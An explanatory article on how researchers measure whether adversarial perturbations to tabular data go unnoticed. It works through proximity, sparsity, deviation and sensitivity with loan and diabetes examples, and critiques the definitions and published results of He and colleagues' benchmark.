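# Measuring whether adversarial perturbations are imperceptible: proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity

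## What it means for an altered input to go unnoticed

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The input can be a photograph, a sound recording, a text or a row of a table, such as a loan application or a patient's test results. Researchers usually also require the alteration, which they call the perturbation, to be imperceptible, so that anyone who sees the input before it reaches the model is unlikely to notice the change.

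In tabular data, each row is a record and each column is a feature. Researchers use four measures to judge whether a change to a record would go unnoticed. Proximity is the distance between the original and the altered record. Sparsity is the number of features that changed. Deviation is also a distance, but it accounts for how the data are spread and which features vary together. Sensitivity is the sum of the changes to the numerical features, each divided by that feature's usual variation. Researchers take low values as a sign that the change would go unnoticed. How reliable that sign is depends on who is looking and whether they can compare the altered record with the original.

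### A photograph and a patient record

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, changed its classification to gibbon, as shown in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

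He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, attacked a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. For one 23-year-old patient, two of their attacks produced these records (six of the eight features):

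| Feature | Original | After DeepFool | After Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 74 | 191.86 | 136.88 |
| Blood pressure | 68 | 58.71 | 62.84 |
| Skin thickness | 28 | 31.59 | 29.65 |
| Insulin | 45 | 13.43 | 43.81 |
| Body mass index | 29.70 | 59.85 | 45.97 |
| Age | 23 | 36.93 | 23.24 |
| Diabetes? | No | Yes | Yes |

Anyone comparing either altered version with the original sees the difference at once. The Carlini-Wagner version is closer to the original, but its glucose value is still nearly twice as high, and even a reader without the original might find an age of 23.24 odd.

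The altered input is x′ = x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the perturbation. The attack succeeds if the model's answer f(x′) differs from the correct label y.

The patient's record needs such large changes partly because it has few features. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of n features by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 numbers in it, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1 the sum grows by 21. With eight features and the same ε and m, it grows by 0.0056. A model with few features can have larger weights, which narrows the gap, but the attacker still has far fewer features to spread a change across.

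### Norms, scaling and the attack budget

A norm measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. If an attack changes three features by 3, −4 and 0, the ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of the changes and gives 7. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change, 4, and the ℓ0 "norm" is the number of features that changed, 2. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that ℓ2 can stay small when many pixels change a little, while a limit on ℓ∞ allows every pixel to change at once, each by up to the same amount.

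All of these measures depend on units. A change of 10 in a blood pressure reading and a change of 10 in a salary are not comparable, so practitioners rescale the columns first. Min-max scaling subtracts a column's smallest value and divides by its range, so every value falls between 0 and 1. If glucose in a data set runs from 0 to 200, a reading of 74 becomes 0.37. Image researchers similarly rescale pixel intensities to between 0 and 1.

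Measuring distance requires numbers, so categories must first be converted. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 would imply that category 3 is further from category 1 than category 2 is. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. However, this adds many columns. In Adult, a census data set that He and colleagues used, the eight categorical features become 98 columns.

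Covariance measures how two features vary together. It is positive for height and weight, since tall people tend to be heavier. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of features, along with each feature's own variance. Deviation uses this matrix to account for unusual combinations, such as a height of 190 cm with a weight of 50 kg, which are each ordinary enough but rare together.

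The attack budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation an attack may make. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) first tried budgets from 2 to 128 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, then kept to 16 or less in the rest of their experiments, because people see changes of that size as slight noise if they see them at all. For their tabular experiments, He and colleagues set a budget of 0.3. On a feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, that is 30% of the range, equal to about 76 pixel steps, or 60 units of glucose in the example above. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a software package for such attacks, warns that a larger budget fools the model more often but also makes the change easier for a person to notice.

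### The attacks

Most of the altered inputs in the experiments on tabular data come from six attacks. All six use the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error rises or falls as each feature increases. The attacker therefore needs access to the model's internals or to a good copy of the model.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the panda, computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the error.
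- The basic iterative method (BIM), by Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small FGSM steps and after each one clips the input back to within the budget.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also repeats small steps within the budget, but starts from a random point inside it, as *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) explains.
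- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the boundary between the model's answers as if it were flat and pushes the input just across the nearest stretch of it.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a sum of two terms, the distance from the original and a penalty for not yet fooling the model, and, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes, searches for the weighting of the two that gives the smallest successful change.
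- LowProFool, by Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, does something similar for tables, but makes changes to important features more expensive, so that the perturbation drifts towards features that matter less.

FGSM, BIM and PGD are bounded attacks, which increase the model's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and LowProFool are unbounded attacks, which have no such limit and search for the smallest change that produces an error. LowProFool uses its own weighted measure of size.

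### Who might notice

Whether a change is imperceptible depends on who is looking, and much of the literature is vague about who that is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no specific security concern behind them. They sorted attacks by what the attacker may change and what a human must not detect. Adding the expert from Ballet and colleagues' work gives four observers.

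The strictest test of whether an altered input goes unnoticed is whether someone who has both it and the original can tell them apart. Gilmer and colleagues call a change that passes this test an indistinguishable perturbation. The test assumes that the observer has the original. In their example of a person in disguise, the undisguised face matters as a starting point only if the defender saw it beforehand. A clinic that keeps the laboratory's printout could compare it with the record in its database, but a bank that receives a loan application from a stranger has no original to compare it with.

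Someone who sees only the altered input judges it by whether it looks real. Gilmer and colleagues call an input that looks real "non-suspicious". They give the example of a recording that sounds like a voicemail or a television advertisement but makes a voice assistant place an order. The listener has never heard a clean version, so the recording's distance from it does not matter to them.

A domain expert also usually has only the altered input, but knows what the values mean. Ballet and colleagues imagine a customer who falsifies a loan application to get past a bank's model. The loan officer has to judge whether the application is credible and fits the model's decision. They assume that the officer will check income and age closely and barely look at the rest, so the customer would do better to lie about something like the number of pets than about income.

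An automatic check can apply a rule, such as "age must lie between 0 and 120", or a statistical test for whether an input lies far from earlier data. Gilmer and colleagues add that the order of moves matters. An attack that ignores the defender's model produces inputs of a fixed kind, which a defender can learn to detect statistically. An attacker who knows the defence can design inputs to evade it, and Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors in this way.

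He and colleagues hold that people notice changes in tables more readily than changes in images. Ballet and colleagues hold that tables are harder to judge, since most people can tell whether a picture looks altered, while reading a record takes expertise. These claims seem to contradict each other, but they concern different observers. He and colleagues show two diabetes records side by side, which a reader can compare digit by digit. Ballet and colleagues have a single application in view. Someone shown only one diabetes record would likewise have nothing to compare it with and would need to know what a normal insulin level is.

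In some attacks, nobody is trying to notice the alteration. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, another of Gilmer and colleagues' cases, accept crude cropping that hides the stream from a copyright filter. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, doubts that imperceptibility should be a requirement at all, because a face verification system that handles millions of images has no person checking them, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. This is a good reason to want models that also withstand visible changes, but it applies less when a loan officer or a doctor reads the record.

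### When the change alters the right answer

An altered input fools the model only if the model's answer is wrong for the altered input. Borji writes this condition as g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x), where f is the model and g is an "oracle", the answer that human experts or accurate physical measurements would give. Researchers call the first requirement, that the true answer stays the same, label preservation. The more common definition replaces this requirement with a distance limit, D(x, x′) < ε, and assumes that an input so close to the original has the same label.

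With images, the assumption fails when the limit is loose. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and at a budget of 128 out of 255 the classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero. But people could no longer recognise the pictures either, so the errors reveal little about the model. A plainly visible change can also leave the correct label unchanged. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues changed pixels by up to a quarter of their range, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. They argued that each pixel means little more than ink or no ink and that people read such digits without difficulty.

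It is harder to tell whether a prediction is wrong with tabular data, because the correct label depends on facts outside the record. In the DeepFool version of the patient above, body mass index has doubled and glucose is 191.86, close to the 200 that indicates diabetes in the reference ranges He and colleagues consulted. If someone entered false values, the patient's health is unchanged and the model is wrong, though a doctor given the same record might be wrong too. If the record describes a real person with those readings, "diabetes" may be a reasonable answer and not a mistake. The attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the model misclassifies, does not distinguish these cases, because He and colleagues compute it against the original record's label.

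A tiny edit to a record can change its correct label. Almost no one would notice an increase in glucose from 199 to 200, but it crosses a diagnostic threshold.

### From pixels to columns

The idea that adversarial changes are invisible began with images. Szegedy and colleagues, whose work started the field, searched for the nearest misclassified image by ℓ2 distance. Goodfellow and colleagues report that the results on ImageNet were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. They then argued for an ℓ∞ limit on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to a smaller change. Carlini and Wagner treated norms as reasonable approximations of human perception, but conceded that none is a perfect measure and left the search for a better one to others.

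Ballet and colleagues studied perceptibility in tabular data, where, they noted, features are not interchangeable in the way pixels are. They measured it with a norm that weights each feature's change by the feature's importance. On a German credit data set, their attack, LowProFool, made larger perturbations on average than DeepFool by ℓ2 distance (0.344 against 0.21) but smaller ones by the weighted distance (0.039 against 0.076). The ranking of two attacks can therefore depend on how perceptibility is defined. The weights came from each feature's correlation with the outcome, as a stand-in for what an expert would check, rather than from loan officers' judgments, and LowProFool minimises the same weighted distance.

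In the following years, Mathov and colleagues wrote rules that protect features an attacker should not touch, Chernikova and Oprea used knowledge of network traffic to constrain the attack, and Kireev and colleagues took into account what each change would cost the attacker. In a July 2024 preprint, published as a journal article in 2025, He and colleagues reviewed this work, found no overall definition of imperceptibility for tabular data and proposed one. They derived seven properties from five criteria. They measure four of the properties with formulas and judge the other three by inspecting individual records.

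| Criterion | Property | How He and colleagues judge it | Does the observer need the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change as little as possible | Proximity | Formula | Yes |
| Change as little as possible | Sparsity | Formula | Yes |
| Stay within the data's distribution | Deviation | Formula | Yes |
| Spare features that vary little | Sensitivity | Formula | Yes |
| Keep the meaning of features | Immutability: some features, such as sex, must not change | Inspection | Yes |
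| Keep the meaning of features | Feasibility: values must be possible | Inspection | No |
| Keep related features consistent | Feature interdependency: age must agree with age group | Inspection | No |

The last column follows from their definitions, though it is not part of their scheme. Each of the four formulas takes the original record as an input, so each applies most directly to an observer who can compare the original with the altered version. The loan officer, who has only one application, cannot calculate any of them. The officer can still spot an impossible value or two inconsistent fields, but He and colleagues offer no measure for these.

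## How the four metrics are calculated

He and colleagues calculate all four metrics from how much an attack changed each feature of a record. In an invented example, a bank holds a loan application from a 40-year-old who earns 50,000 a year and spends 30% of it on debt. These are also the average values in the bank's data. Min-max scaling converts ages from 20 to 70, incomes from 0 to 100,000 and debt ratios from 0% to 100% into numbers between 0 and 1.

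| Feature | Applicant | Scaled value | Standard deviation (scaled) | Standard deviation (ordinary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 10 years |
| Income | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| Debt ratio | 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 5 percentage points |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance of a value from its column's average. Older applicants in these data tend to earn more. The correlation between age and income is 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The debt ratio is not correlated with age or income.

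The attacker is considering four changes:

| Change | In scaled units | Altered application |
|---|---|---|
| A | Income +0.10 | Age 40, income 60,000, debt ratio 30% |
| B | Debt ratio +0.10 | Age 40, income 50,000, debt ratio 40% |
| C | Age +0.20, income +0.10 | Age 50, income 60,000, debt ratio 30% |
| D | Age +0.20, income −0.10 | Age 50, income 40,000, debt ratio 30% |

### Proximity

Proximity uses the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms from the previous section. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to the individual features, and the bars mean that a minus sign does not count, the formulas are:

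- ℓ1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …
- ℓ2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)
- ℓ∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …

Changes A and B each move one feature by 0.10, so all three norms are 0.10. For C and D, ℓ1 is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, ℓ2 is √(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.22, and ℓ∞ is 0.20.

The choice of norm can reverse which of two perturbations ranks as larger. If the attacker raises all three features by 0.10, ℓ1 is 0.30, ℓ2 is 0.17 and ℓ∞ is 0.10. If the attacker raises only age, by 0.20, every norm is 0.20. The change to three features is therefore larger by ℓ1 but smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. ℓ2 squares each change, so one change of 0.20 contributes four times as much to the sum as one change of 0.10. This makes ℓ2 rise fastest when an attack makes a big change to a single feature, while ℓ1 depends only on the total amount of change.

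Proximity does not adjust for how much each feature normally varies. An extra 10,000 of income and an extra 10 percentage points on the debt ratio both count as 0.10, although debt ratios in the bank's data vary only half as much as incomes.

### Sparsity

Sparsity, the number of altered features, is 1 for A and B and 2 for C and D. The size of a change doesn't affect it, so raising the applicant's income by one unit of currency scores the same as doubling it.

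He and colleagues count the altered features because a table has few features compared with an image, so each additional change is more conspicuous. This is plausible for someone comparing two versions of an application line by line, since the count is the number of lines that differ.

The number of altered features is hard to compare across data sets. Eight is every feature in the diabetes data from the previous section, but only about a quarter of the 30 in a breast cancer data set that He and colleagues also used. Their 2024 paper therefore compares sparsity only within a data set. The same group later built a benchmark, a fixed collection of data sets, models and attacks for comparing methods. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of features that changed. By that measure, A and B score 33% and C and D score 67%.

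The share of changed features also depends on what counts as a feature. The benchmark counts 105 features in the census data set Adult, 99 of them one-hot columns. An attack that changes all six numerical features of a person's record changes 6 of 105 features, or about 6%. Counting each of the eight categorical features once would give 6 of 14, or 43%.

### Sensitivity

The formula for sensitivity is:

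SEN = |δ₁|/σ₁ + |δ₂|/σ₂ + …

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first numerical feature across the whole data set, σ₂ that of the second, and so on.

Raising income by 0.10 (A) gives 0.10/0.10 = 1. Raising the debt ratio by the same amount (B) gives 0.10/0.05 = 2, because debt ratios vary less. Changes C and D both give 0.20/0.20 + 0.10/0.10 = 2. The score is the sum of the features' changes, measured in standard deviations, so it rises fastest when an attack alters a feature that varies little between records.

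The formula that He and colleagues use is adapted from work on images. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) objected that the usual norms give every pixel the same importance, although people notice some changes much more easily than others. They drew on contrast masking, a finding from vision research that a busy background hides changes that would stand out against a plain one. They illustrated this by altering ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount, once on a cluttered desk and once on a black bag on the floor. The altered pixels are hard to find on the desk, but a person with normal eyesight can see them on the bag.

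For each pixel, Luo and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the values in a small square around it, for example the pixel and its eight neighbours. They call 1 divided by that standard deviation the pixel's "perturbation sensitivity". They then multiply each pixel's change by its sensitivity and add up the products.

Suppose the nine pixels on the bag alternate between 0.10 and 0.12, and those on the desk between 0.20 and 0.80. The standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.30. A change of 0.05 to the central pixel then scores about 5 on the bag and about 0.17 on the desk, a thirtyfold difference.

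Luo and colleagues used this distance to guide an attack. In each round, their algorithm estimates how much a change to each pixel would help to fool the model, divides that by the pixel's sensitivity and alters the pixels with the highest results. In their experiments, it altered 20 pixels by 0.01 per round. The algorithm stops when the total distance reaches a limit, which users choose according to the image.

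He and colleagues replaced the square of neighbouring pixels with a column of the table, because a table has no equivalent of a pixel's surroundings. The column next to income might be age or a postcode. They measure how much a feature varies over all the records in the data set, which changes the metric in several ways.

In a photograph, the same change to a pixel can score differently depending on the pixel's neighbours. In the table version, each feature has one fixed standard deviation, so an extra 5 percentage points of debt scores 1 for every applicant. The closest match to a pixel's neighbours would be a group of similar applicants. In the bank's data, incomes among people of the same age have a standard deviation of only 6,000, but the formula uses 10,000 for everyone.

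Someone who looks at a photograph sees the cluttered desk around the altered pixel, which hides the change. But someone who reads a loan application does not see the other applications used to calculate the standard deviation. An experienced loan officer may know that most debt ratios in these data lie between 20% and 40% and become suspicious of a value outside that range. A clerk who checks the altered application against a paper copy would spot a changed debt ratio as easily as a changed income.

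Luo et al. could draw on research on contrast masking in human vision. He et al. adopt the criterion that a change has a more pronounced effect on a feature with a narrow distribution, but they have no comparable research on how people read records. Dividing by the standard deviation is a reasonable way to express how unusual a change is, but the evidence from contrast masking does not apply to tables.

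### Deviation

Sensitivity considers one feature at a time, whereas deviation also reflects how features vary together. He and colleagues measure deviation with the Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool for finding outliers.

For example, suppose age and income have a correlation of 0.8 and standard deviations of 10 years and 10,000. An applicant who is ten years older than another then earns 8,000 more on average (0.8 standard deviations). Among people of the same age, income has a standard deviation of only 6,000 (10,000 × √(1 − 0.8²)).

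Change A raises the applicant's income by 10,000 and leaves the age at 40. Among people of the same age, income has a standard deviation of 6,000, so the deviation of A is 10,000/6,000 = 1.67. Change B moves the debt ratio by 0.10. The debt ratio has no correlation with the other features, so the deviation of B is the change divided by the ratio's overall standard deviation, 0.10/0.05 = 2.00.

For C and D, the deviation has two parts, one for age and one for income. Both changes make the applicant ten years older, which is one standard deviation of age. The normal income rise for that change in age is 8,000. In C the income rises by 10,000, which is 2,000 too much, or 0.33 of the 6,000. In D the income falls by 10,000, which is 18,000 short, or 3 times the 6,000. The deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two parts, which is √(1² + 0.33²) = 1.05 for C and √(1² + 3²)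 = 3.16 for D.

With many features this route becomes laborious, and the general formula does the same work with matrices:

MD = √(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ)

δ is the list of changes written as a row, and δᵀ is the same list written as a column. V is the covariance matrix, and V⁻¹ is its inverse, the matrix counterpart of 1 divided by a number. With a single feature, V is the variance σ², and the formula reduces to |δ|/σ.

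For the loan data, the variances are the squared standard deviations: 0.04 for age, 0.01 for income and 0.0025 for the debt ratio. The covariance of age and income is their correlation times both standard deviations, 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.016. The covariances with the debt ratio are zero.

Since the debt ratio stands apart, its entry in the inverse is 1/0.0025 = 400. The block for age and income needs the determinant, the product of the two variances minus the squared covariance: 0.04 × 0.01 − 0.016² = 0.000144. To invert the block, one swaps the two variances, reverses the sign of the covariance and divides everything by the determinant. That gives 0.01/0.000144 = 69.4 for age, 0.04/0.000144 = 277.8 for income and −0.016/0.000144 = −111.1 for the pair. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so the squared distance is:

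MD² = 69.4 × (age change)² + 277.8 × (income change)² − 222.2 × (age change) × (income change) + 400 × (debt change)²

| Change | Age | Income | Age and income together | Debt ratio | MD² | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| C | 2.78 | 2.78 | −4.44 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| D | 2.78 | 2.78 | +4.44 | 0 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

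The rows show rounded values. In C, age and income rise together, so the product of the two changes is positive and the formula subtracts 4.44. In D, they move in opposite directions, so the product is negative and the formula adds 4.44 instead.

In the benchmark, He and colleagues label an altered record an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a cut-off, and they report the outlier rate, the share of altered records above it. The cut-off comes from the chi-squared distribution. If the features follow bell curves, the squared distances of records from the centre of the data have this distribution. With three features, 5% of ordinary records would have a squared distance above 7.81, so the cut-off for the distance is √7.81 = 2.80. Only D exceeds it, so the outlier rate for the four changes is 25%. At a stricter level of 1%, the cut-off is 3.37, D falls below it and the outlier rate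 is zero.

### The four changes compared

| Change | Proximity (ℓ2) | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income up | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| B: debt ratio up | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| C: older, with a higher income | 0.22 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| D: older, with a lower income | 0.22 | 2 | 2 | 3.16 |

C ties with D as the farthest from the original by proximity, but it is the nearest by deviation. It is nearer even than A, which changes only one feature and by no more than C changes it. This is because the Mahalanobis distance is short along the direction in which the data already vary. Older customers tend to earn more, so an applicant who becomes ten years older and earns 10,000 more still fits the usual pattern. An applicant whose income rises with no change in age departs from it slightly, and one who becomes older and earns less departs from it much further.

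Only deviation differs between C and D, because the other three metrics don't depend on the direction of a change. Proximity uses the square or absolute value of each change, sparsity counts the changed features, and sensitivity uses absolute values. Deviation differs because age and income are correlated. Without that correlation, C and D would both have a deviation of 1.41, and A would have a deviation of 1.

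Sensitivity is the only metric that gives B, C and D the same score. One large change to a feature with little variation scores the same as two changes of one standard deviation each.

Which of the four changes is hardest to notice depends on the observer. Someone with both versions of the application would find one altered line in A and two in C, so proximity and sparsity describe that person's task better. A loan officer with only the altered version sees a 50-year-old who earns 60,000 in C, which looks normal because the average for that age in the bank's data is 58,000. In D, the 50-year-old earns 40,000. If incomes follow a bell curve, only about one 50-year-old in 740 earns that little. Deviation matches the officer's view well here, but partly because the original applicant was average in every respect.

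### The same words for different quantities

The 2024 paper and the benchmark use the same four names but define them differently. Sparsity, for example, is a count in one and a percentage in the other. In both, high sparsity means that many features changed, which is the opposite of the mathematical usage, where a sparse list consists mostly of zeros. Similarly, a higher proximity value means a greater distance, although He and colleagues describe attacks with smaller distances as having "better proximity".

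The explanations of sensitivity differ more. In the 2024 paper, the metric concerns features with a narrow distribution. In the benchmark's preprint, He and colleagues describe it as a check on whether an attack changed "sensitive features", which may be critical for some applications. A lender would take that to mean features such as sex or ethnic origin. The formula does not measure this. It leaves out categorical features, so an attack that changes an applicant's recorded sex adds nothing to the score. Unlike LowProFool's weights, it also does not measure a feature's importance, since a feature can vary very little and have no influence on the loan decision.

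The journal version, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues), dropped the reference to sensitive features and called the metric a "variance-normalised" distance, but its formula still divides by the standard deviation. Dividing by the variance would give 10 for change A (0.10/0.01) and 40 for change B (0.10/0.0025), instead of 1 and 2.

The descriptions of deviation conflict over where the distance is measured from, which affects the results. In the 2024 paper, He and colleagues describe deviation as a sign of whether an altered record lies outside the data's distribution, but their formula measures from the original record. In the preprint of the benchmark, they define it in words as the distance from the original data sets, and elsewhere as how far the altered features are from their original values. Their formula again measures from the original record. In the journal version, they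 define the distance as measured from the average of the data and call a record an outlier on that basis, but their formula for the outlier rate measures from the original record.

The two distances are the same for the average applicant in the example but differ for anyone else. Suppose the original application comes from a 30-year-old who earns 60,000 and has an average debt ratio. This applicant's age is one standard deviation below average, and their income is one standard deviation above. Change D turns this person into a 40-year-old who earns 50,000, exactly the average applicant. Change C produces a 40-year-old who earns 70,000.

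| Change to the 30-year-old's application | Distance from the original record | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| C: older, with a higher income | 1.05 | 3.33 |
| D: older, with a lower income | 3.16 | 0 |

With the cut-off of 2.80, D is an outlier by distance from the original record, and C is an outlier by distance from the average. An automatic check without access to the original can calculate only the distance from the average.

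## What algebra shows about the metrics

All four metrics start from the same list of changes, so some of them must agree whatever the attack or the data, and algebra shows where they overlap. It also shows that the outlier rate and the Imperceptibility Score, which the benchmark uses to combine the metrics into one number, can rank a conspicuous change as better than a subtle one.

### How far the metrics overlap

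Divide the change to each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation, and call the results z₁, z₂ and so on. Sensitivity is the ℓ1 norm of these standardised changes. If the features are uncorrelated, deviation is the ℓ2 norm of the same numbers. An ℓ2 norm is never larger than the ℓ1 norm of the same list, and an ℓ1 norm is never more than √n times the ℓ2 norm, so with n numerical features:

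deviation ≤ sensitivity ≤ √n × deviation

When features are uncorrelated, deviation equals sensitivity if an attack changes a single feature. For a given deviation, sensitivity is highest when the attack changes every feature by the same number of standard deviations. With 30 uncorrelated features, changing each one by 0.2 standard deviations gives a sensitivity of 6 and a deviation of 1.10. Changing one feature by 1.10 standard deviations gives 1.10 for both. Sensitivity therefore penalises spreading changes thinly over many features, while deviation does not.

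Correlation breaks the inequality. For two features with correlation r, the deviation formula can be rearranged as:

MD² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2 + 2r) + (z₁ − z₂)² / (2 − 2r)

In the loan example, change C raised age and income by one standard deviation each, so only the first term counts. Change D moved them in opposite directions, so only the second term counts. Both changes have a sensitivity of 2. The deviation of D is 3.16, which is greater than its sensitivity. The deviation of C is 1.05, and √n times that is less than 2. If the correlation were 0.99, the deviation would be 1.00 for C and 14.1 for D.

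Deviation thus adds only the correlations between columns to the information in the standardised changes. When a table's columns are nearly independent, low deviation and low sensitivity are nearly the same finding, so together they give little more evidence than either does alone.

Proximity and sparsity overlap too. If an attack changes k features, none by more than ε, the ℓ2 distance is at most ε√k. FGSM tries to move every feature by the full budget, so its ℓ2 distance is predictably close to ε√n for a table with n columns. With a budget of 0.3, that is 0.67 for five columns and 1.64 for 30. On the breast cancer data, which have 30 columns, He and colleagues report an ℓ2 distance of 1.49 for FGSM against a logistic regression. Differences in these distances between data sets therefore mostly reflect the number of columns.

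### Changes of unit

Sparsity doesn't depend on units, because a feature that changes in pounds also changes in pence. Sensitivity doesn't either, since the change and the standard deviation scale together. Deviation is also independent of units, and it stays the same under some changes to the features themselves. If the bank replaced monthly debt with income minus monthly debt, the Mahalanobis distance wouldn't change, because the covariance matrix would adjust to the new column. Sensitivity and sparsity would both change, since an extra pound of income, with debt unchanged, would now alter two columns.

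Proximity depends on how the analyst scales the columns, and with min-max scaling it depends on each column's smallest and largest values. Suppose the bank has 10,000 customers and adds one who earns 1,000,000, while the altered application stays the same. The income range grows from 100,000 to 1,000,000, so the extra 10,000 in change A falls from 0.10 to 0.01 on the scaled axis. The standard deviation of income rises from 10,000 to about 13,800, so the sensitivity of A falls only from 1 to 0.72.

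None of this holds for nonlinear changes of unit. If the bank records the logarithm of income, only sparsity stays the same.

If a table has redundant columns, such as annual and monthly income, one change counts twice in sensitivity and sparsity, and its ℓ2 distance is about 1.4 times as large. He and colleagues remove exact duplicates before their experiments. They also remove constant columns, because sensitivity can't be calculated when a column's standard deviation is zero. Near-duplicates remain, and deviation is the only one of the four metrics that accounts for them.

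### Deviation from the wrong point

As printed, the deviation formula measures from the original record and not from the average. Let a be the distance of the original record from the average, and b the distance between the original and the altered record, both as Mahalanobis distances. The altered record's distance from the average can then be anything from |a − b| to a + b, depending on the direction of the change. Two changes to loan applications, both with an average debt ratio, reach these limits:

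| Original | Altered | Distance from the original | Altered record's distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, income 38,000 | Age 55, income 62,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Age 40, income 65,000 | Age 40, income 80,000 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the altered applicant earns exactly the average for a 55-year-old, but the record counts as an outlier because its distance of 3.0 exceeds the 5% cut-off of 2.80. In the second row, the applicant earns 30,000 more than the average 40-year-old, or five standard deviations for that age. The record still passes because its distance of 2.5 is below the cut-off.

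The cut-off adds a second error. It comes from a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, which describes squared distances from the average, not between two records. The difference between the ages of two independent customers has twice the variance of a single age, and every other entry in the covariance matrix doubles too. The squared Mahalanobis distance between two genuine records is therefore twice a chi-squared variable, and it exceeds the cut-off far more than 5% of the time.

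With 30 features, the 5% cut-off for the squared distance is 43.8. Two genuine records exceed it whenever a chi-squared variable with 30 degrees of freedom exceeds half of that, 21.9, which happens 86% of the time. The share grows with the number of features:

| Features | Cut-off for the squared distance | Genuine pairs above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | 27% |
| 8 | 15.5 | 46% |
| 30 | 43.8 | 86% |
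| 50 | 67.5 | 96% |

So if an attacker replaced one patient's record in a 30-feature table with another real patient's, the formula would usually classify the result as an outlier.

Attacks usually move a record much less than the gap between two patients, and for such small changes the formula tends to miss outliers instead of flagging ordinary records. Suppose an attack changes one of 30 uncorrelated features by six standard deviations. The squared distance from the original is 36, below the cut-off of 43.8, so the record passes. Measured from the average, an ordinary record already has a squared distance of about 30, and the change adds 36 on average, for a total of about 66, well above the cut-off.

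Measuring distance from the average is better but still weak when a table has many columns. A change of three standard deviations in one feature would bring the average total to 39, which is under the cut-off, because ordinary variation in the other 29 features hides it. There can also be few records near the average. If a bank's customers are mostly students and pensioners, a 45-year-old is near the average age and has a low distance, although the bank has few such customers. Detectors that estimate the density of records around a point avoid this problem.

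### What the published results contain

The results table in the journal version of *TabAttackBench* indicates whether the published outlier rates use the distance from the original record or from the average. Against three models, the Carlini-Wagner attack left the records so close to the originals that the average ℓ2 distance rounds to 0.0000. An outlier rate based on the original record should then be zero or close to it, but He and colleagues report these rates:

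| Data set | Model | Average ℓ2 distance | Outlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | 0.0000 | 16.0% |
| jm1, software defects | Logistic regression | 0.0000 | 15.5% |
| COMPAS, criminal justice | FTTransformer, a neural network for tables | 0.0000 | 6.3% |

Distance from the average would explain these rates, because some genuine records are far from the average before the attack. On Adult, the rate is 15.98% for both the multilayer perceptron and the logistic regression, although the attack on the logistic regression moved the records by 0.05 on average. That looks like the base rate for unaltered records. A covariance matrix with nearly redundant columns could also turn a tiny change into a large distance, but producing the same rate for two models would be a coincidence.

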